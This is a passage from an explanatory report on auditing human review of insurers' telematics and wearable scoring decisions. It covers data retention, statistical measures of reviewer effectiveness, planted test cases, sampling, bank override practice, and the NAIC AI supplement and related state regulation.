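**Access limits** can reduce the intrusion without destroying evidence. At ten acceleration readings per second, an hour of driving a day produces 3.24 million readings in 90 days. To settle the Mill Lane dispute, the reviewer needs only the 600 readings from one minute, the matching positions and perhaps a short stretch on either side. The software can show her that part and require a reason before it opens any other journey. It should also log who opened which data.

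**Separate storage** keeps routes and medical documents out of the main case file. The file can contain a reference number for dashcam footage, while the footage itself is kept where complaints staff can't browse it.

**Deletion periods** should depend on what each kind of data is for. British customers generally have at least six years after an event to take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but only six months after the insurer's final answer. Keeping every route for six years because a few customers might complain would be hard to justify. An insurer could use periods like these instead:

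| Data | Who can see them | Deletion | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings that led to no adverse decision | Technical staff investigating a fault | 30 days after they leave the 90-day score | Time to notice a late error |
| Readings behind an adverse decision | Assigned reviewer, technical staff and auditor | After one year, or six months after the final answer to a complaint if later | Covers the next renewal and an appeal |
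| Score, events without routes, rationale and notices | Complaints staff and auditor | After six years | Covers most complaints and contract claims |
| Medical evidence | Assigned reviewer and, if necessary, an auditor | Six months after the final answer, unless a dispute continues | Covers an appeal |

These periods are suggestions for the invented policy. An insurer that uses a year of driving to set the renewal price would have to keep the readings longer. Once an insurer sends an adverse notice, it should stop any automatic deletion of the readings that led to it. Otherwise, the evidence could be deleted before the driver's deadline to challenge the decision.

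Some drivers will complain after the insurer has deleted the readings. The insurer chose the deletion period, so it shouldn't treat the event as correct just because nobody can now disprove it. If the driver has a plausible account and the insurer has kept only the word "speeding", it would be fairer to exclude the event.

For medical evidence, the reviewer can write a short note, such as "hospital letter confirms arrival at 08:31", which stays in the file after the insurer deletes the letter. Later auditors will have to trust the note, which is a real drawback, but a motor insurer has little reason to keep someone's diagnosis for six years.

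Insurers should keep the most detailed data from wearables for a shorter time, because a life insurance policy can last for decades. If the score uses weekly activity totals, the insurer can keep those and delete the second-by-second pulse readings once the customer has had time to dispute each week's total. The pulse readings might be the only evidence that the strap was loose, so the insurer should tell the customer when it will delete them.

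The insurer can delete personal data without breaking an append-only log if it keeps the data outside the chain and puts only each record's fingerprint in the chain. It should add a long random number to each record before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise, somebody could calculate the fingerprint of every speed from 0 to 150 mph and see which matched. When the period ends, the insurer deletes the record and its random number. An auditor can still use the remaining fingerprint to check the chain, but nobody can use it to work out how fast the driver was going.

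## How can an auditor tell whether human review works?

An insurer can keep complete, tamper-proof records of reviews that achieve nothing. To learn whether reviews correct wrong decisions, an auditor has to count results across many cases and check some of those results against evidence that the reviewers didn't produce.

### Five measures

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
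| Override rate | Overrides divided by cases reviewed | Reviewers may override sound scores to keep profitable customers |
| Share of challenges upheld | Challenges that change the result, divided by all challenges decided | Drivers with good cases may never complain |
| Missed-error rate | Wrong decisions left in place, divided by all wrong decisions | The auditor can count only the errors she can detect |
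| Review time | Median minutes from opening a file to deciding it | A reviewer may leave a file open over lunch |
| Difference between groups | Any of these measures for one group, compared with another | One group's challenges may be stronger |

An auditor should count corrections of faulty data separately from exceptions to a rule, although many people call both overrides. Suppose reviewers change 50 of 1,000 cancellations. If 45 of the changes correct a speed limit, the insurer has a bad map, but if 45 are exceptions for emergencies, the map may be fine and the cancellation rule too rigid.

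The auditor should look at each reviewer's times separately, because a team's median can be ten minutes even if one person spends 30 seconds on every file.

### Accurate scores or passive reviewers

A low override rate can mean that the scores are accurate or that the reviewers are passive. Suppose review teams at two insurers each check 1,000 cancellations before the notices go out, and each team changes 20 of them, an override rate of 2%. At the first insurer, only those 20 cancellations were wrong. At the second, 200 were wrong and the team missed 180.

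An auditor can tell the two teams apart by using test cases with known errors. She takes files whose data she has verified, plants a fault in some of them and adds them all to the reviewers' normal queue. If she plants 50 faults, the good team should find nearly all of them and the passive team about five. Airports test X-ray screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to pictures of real bags.

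The faults planted in test files have to resemble real ones. Most reviewers would question a small hatchback doing 125 mph, but few might notice that the software had put a car on a parallel road 15 metres away. Drivers' past challenges are a good source of realistic faults, though the auditor should add some that drivers rarely notice. Reviewers can know that the insurer runs such tests, but they should not know which files are tests. The insurer must also make sure that no test file triggers a cancellation notice to a real driver.

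Some test files should contain no fault. Otherwise, a reviewer who changed every decision would get a perfect result. With both kinds of file, the auditor can also estimate how many real decisions are wrong:

share changed = error rate × share of errors found + (1 − error rate) × share of sound decisions wrongly changed

Suppose reviewers find 40 of 50 planted faults (80%), wrongly change one of 50 correct files (2%), and change 5% of real decisions. The error rate before review is (5% − 2%) / (80% − 2%), or about 3.8%. In 1,000 real decisions, about 38 would be wrong. The reviewers would fix about 31 of those and wrongly change about 19 correct decisions, so nearly two in five of their changes would be mistakes.

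A reviewer who makes one mistake in 50 correctly scored files could have a true error rate on such files anywhere from under 0.5% to about 10%. The auditor would need several hundred correctly scored files to rely on the result.

Test files can also show whether reviewers treat groups differently. Suppose 200 drivers under 25 and 200 older drivers challenge decisions, and reviewers uphold 20 of the younger drivers' challenges and 40 of the older drivers'. If both groups had the same chance of success, a gap this large would occur less than once in 100 times. But the younger drivers may have had weaker cases, so the auditor can give reviewers matched test files that differ only in the driver's age. If the older drivers still do better, the reviewers are the cause, not the evidence. She should also compare how many people in each group challenge decisions.

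### Errors that nobody challenged

In an invented example, an insurer makes 10,000 adverse decisions in a year. Drivers challenge 400 of them and reviewers reverse 60, or 15%. An auditor then randomly samples 300 of the other 9,600 decisions, reconstructs each score and checks the data against independent evidence. She finds nine errors, or 3%. If the same rate applies to all 9,600, about 288 are wrong.

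Another random sample would probably give a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval shows how far off the estimate might be. By the Wilson method, which works well for rare errors, the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of errors in the sample, n is the number of files and z is 1.96. With p = 0.03 and n = 300, the interval runs from about 1.6% to 5.6%, or roughly 150 to 540 wrong decisions among the 9,600.

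Applying the 15% reversal rate to the unchallenged decisions would give 1,440 errors, far above the top of that range. The 15% comes from drivers who chose to complain, many of them probably because they had noticed a mistake. Some of the 60 reversals may also have been exceptions for emergencies, where the data were right. The same method could give too low a figure for faults that drivers can't see. If drivers can't check which speed limits the insurer uses, few will challenge an outdated one, even if it affects many scores.

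The sample also gives a missed-error rate. If all 60 reversals corrected real errors and none of the 340 rejected challenges deserved to succeed, there were about 348 wrong decisions, of which 288 (83%) stayed in place. Given sampling uncertainty, the rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 90%. An insurer that reported only the share of challenges upheld would not reveal this. The auditor should also sample the rejected challenges, because reviewers may have wrongly rejected some.

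Even a careful auditor will miss some errors if she uses only the insurer's data, where a bus journey can look just like a drive. She would probably find more than nine errors if she also asked the 300 drivers about the trips behind their scores.

### How many files to check

An auditor who only wants to know whether a fault is common needs fewer files. She should define the fault in advance, for instance as a rationale that cites no evidence. If 5% of all files have the fault, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because the chance that all 59 are free of it is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%.

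| Share of files with the fault | Files needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

If an auditor checks 59 files for a fault and finds none, the fault probably affects fewer than 5% of files, but it may still exist. If 1% of files had it, a sample of 59 would miss it 55% of the time.

These figures apply only if the auditor selects the files at random from a complete list. If the insurer picks them, it can leave out the bad ones. The auditor may also need a separate sample for each reviewer, because a sample of 59 will include only about one file from a reviewer who handles 2% of the cases.

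### Bank overrides

Banks have long used credit scores to decide whom to lend to, and American bank examiners look at overrides in each direction. In a low-side override, a bank lends to someone who scored below its minimum. In a high-side override, it refuses someone who scored above the minimum. An overall override rate doesn't separate the two, so a bank that made 50 exceptions last year might have approved 50 applicants with low scores or refused 50 with high ones.

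Loan officers record a standard reason code for each exception, such as "large savings" or "unstable income". The bank can then compare the default rate of low-side loans with that of loans just above the minimum. If 8% of the exceptions default against 4% of the other loans, the officers are choosing badly. The bank can't do this for high-side overrides because, as in the bail study, it has no outcome data for the people it refused.

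Federal fair-lending examination procedures from 2009 also list high override rates and a lack of clear guidance on overrides as warning signs of discrimination.

A motor insurer could borrow most of this. It would count a driver who keeps her policy despite a score of 57 separately from one who loses it despite a score of 63, and record a reason for each. These invented figures show what an auditor might notice:

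| Direction | Reason code | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the policy below the minimum | Medical emergency | 40 |
| Kept the policy below the minimum | Customer has other policies with us | 70 |
| Cancelled the policy above the minimum | Other | 30 |

The 70 cases suggest that the insurer is rewarding valuable customers rather than correcting unfair results. "Other" does not explain why those 30 drivers lost their cover even though they had met the minimum, so the auditor should read their files first.

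Insurers will find it harder than banks to learn from later results because claims are so rare, as the earlier example of the 1,900 drivers showed.

### The American commissioners' questions

The 2023 model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) describes the information about AI that regulators may request in an examination, according to NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The bulletin also lets insurers consider how much people are involved in the final decision when choosing how strict their controls should be, so it is important to check whether that involvement is real. Roughly half the states have adopted the bulletin, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

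The NAIC then wrote a set of questionnaires for examiners, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, and later renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. The supplement isn't a certification scheme, a rating system or a new law, as PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* points out. Version 5.0 of NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, from August 2026, has four exhibits:

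| Exhibit | Subject | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| A | How much AI the insurer uses | Number of systems in pricing, underwriting and other areas, and the types of model |
| B | How the insurer governs AI | Board's role, staff training, handling of complaints, and checks on suppliers |
| C | High-risk models | Version, limitations, date of the last test, and action by regulators |
| D | Data | Telematics, driving behaviour and bought-in risk scores, with the supplier's name |

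Twelve states began testing the questionnaires in March 2026. The plan in NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) listed Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Mondaq's *What To Do If You Receive An NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* adds California and Louisiana. According to the August minutes of the NAIC's working group on AI (NAIC, 2026), some states used the questionnaires in examinations they had already planned and others sent them separately. Each state could also change the questions. The pilot was therefore a reasonable test of whether the questions made sense, but its results couldn't be used to compare insurers or to tell whose reviewers caught the most errors.

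Version 5.0 asks whether a person is involved in decisions that directly affect consumers, how the insurer finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. Exhibit C asks whether each model automates a decision, suggests one or only provides information. None of the exhibits asks how often reviewers change a decision, so an insurer whose staff approve everything could truthfully answer that a person is involved.

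Version 7.0, which the working group circulated before its autumn meeting, goes further. According to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), it tells regulators to consider whether reviewers have real authority to change or escalate a decision, whether they use that authority and document its use, and whether they are qualified to judge the system. It also suggests override and escalation rates as evidence that the review process works. Those rates are useful, but as the two teams with the same 2% rate showed, a regulator would also need results from test cases or a random sample.

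The August minutes suggest a reason for regulators to ask for such evidence. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the working group that the most consistent answer he gets about AI governance is that a human is in the loop. He said most of these answers come in conversation, and he had not seen much documentation. He thinks an insurer should be able to show a case in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. One such case would show that people can intervene, but not that they do so often enough.

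### What the industry objected to

Insurers' trade groups criticised the project from early on. Writing for the American Council of Life Insurers in December, Gyger, Leifer and Bayerle (2025) asked in *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* for a more targeted tool that avoided unnecessary complexity and protected confidential information. The confidentiality concern is reasonable because competitors would be interested in a list of an insurer's models and suppliers. The NAIC says each state will protect the responses under its own examination laws.

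The working group received more than 20 comment letters on version 6.0 and accepted many of the requests. The most important change for telematics is that regulators may now leave some or all generalised linear models out of the supplement, along with other simple predictive models, on the grounds that rate filings already provide enough oversight. The Poisson pricing model described earlier is a generalised linear model. According to Legal 500, the exclusion remains at the regulator's discretion, although the industry wanted it to be automatic.

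A rate filing lets a regulator check a pricing formula, but not whether a reviewer would notice that a car was on a different road from the one in the data. A regulator who exempted a telematics model from scrutiny because it was simple could miss the problems that have caused drivers to lose their policies. It would be better to skip the technical questions about such a model's design but still ask about human review.

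The industry also wanted "adverse consumer impact" to cover only outcomes that break insurance rules. The working group refused, so the term could include a lawful premium increase or non-renewal. The broader definition suits an audit of human review because an insurer can follow its rules exactly and still cancel a policy because of a wrong speed reading.

Version 7.0 pairs questions with requests for documents but doesn't specify how much proof an examiner needs. It leaves regulators to consult the NAIC's existing handbooks on when an insurer's own account is enough. State bank supervisors were more specific in their September 2026 AI framework, which includes step-by-step examination procedures, according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026).

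The working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the NAIC's autumn meeting, which Dechert's *NAIC Fall Meeting* (2026) lists for 14 to 17 November. It is unclear whether the commissioners adopted it. Legal 500's article on version 7.0, dated 18 November, still describes adoption as a plan. Even if adopted, the exhibits would be optional, and each state would decide when to use them.

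Colorado's binding regulation on how insurers govern algorithms took effect for life insurers in November 2023, and the state extended it to private motor and health insurers in October 2025. Insurers must have a documented governance framework, keep an inventory of their models and have a process for handling consumers' complaints about them. The regulation covers outside consumer data and the models that use it, so it is most relevant to an insurer that buys a driving score. An insurer that scores only the trips from its own app might argue that the regulation doesn't apply. The regulation doesn't set a standard for how many errors a reviewer must catch.

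### Acting on the findings

Imsirovic told the working group that when monitoring shows a problem with a model, he would look for a changed threshold, a limit on the model's use or additional human review. In his view, a dashboard that never leads to any change is weak evidence of good governance. The same test applies to an audit of reviewers, which should lead to changes when it finds a problem.

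Overrides can show that the model needs to change. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and another federal bank regulator told banks that a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve results, often means a model needs revision. If a motor insurer's reviewers keep excusing hard braking at the same badly designed junction, the insurer should stop counting those events for everyone who drives there.

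An auditor may also find that the threshold is too strict for the quality of the data. Suppose she recalculates several hundred scores and finds that errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three points. A driver who deserves 63 then has about a 16% chance of scoring below the minimum of 60. Lowering the minimum to 57 would cut this to about 2%. But it would also reduce the chance that a driver who deserves only 55 falls below the minimum, from 95% to 75%. If the insurer doesn't want to keep more such drivers, it could leave the minimum at 60 and have a person examine every score from 57 to 60 before cancelling. This would help only if the reviewers had done well on the test cases.

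If the errors come from a supplier, the insurer needs to correct every affected file, not only those in the sample. Suppose six of the nine errors in the earlier example involve speed limits from one company's map. The insurer should search all 10,000 decisions for events that relied on those limits, recalculate the scores and contact the affected drivers without waiting for them to complain. It should stop cancelling policies on the basis of that map until the supplier has fixed it. The supplier's contract should also set the number of errors that would allow the insurer to end it, because the two companies are unlikely to agree on a number after the audit.

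The auditor then has to check whether the changes worked. If she takes another 300 unchallenged decisions the following year and finds three errors instead of nine, the improvement could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of confirming a fall in the error rate from 3% to 1%, she would need about 770 decisions from each year.
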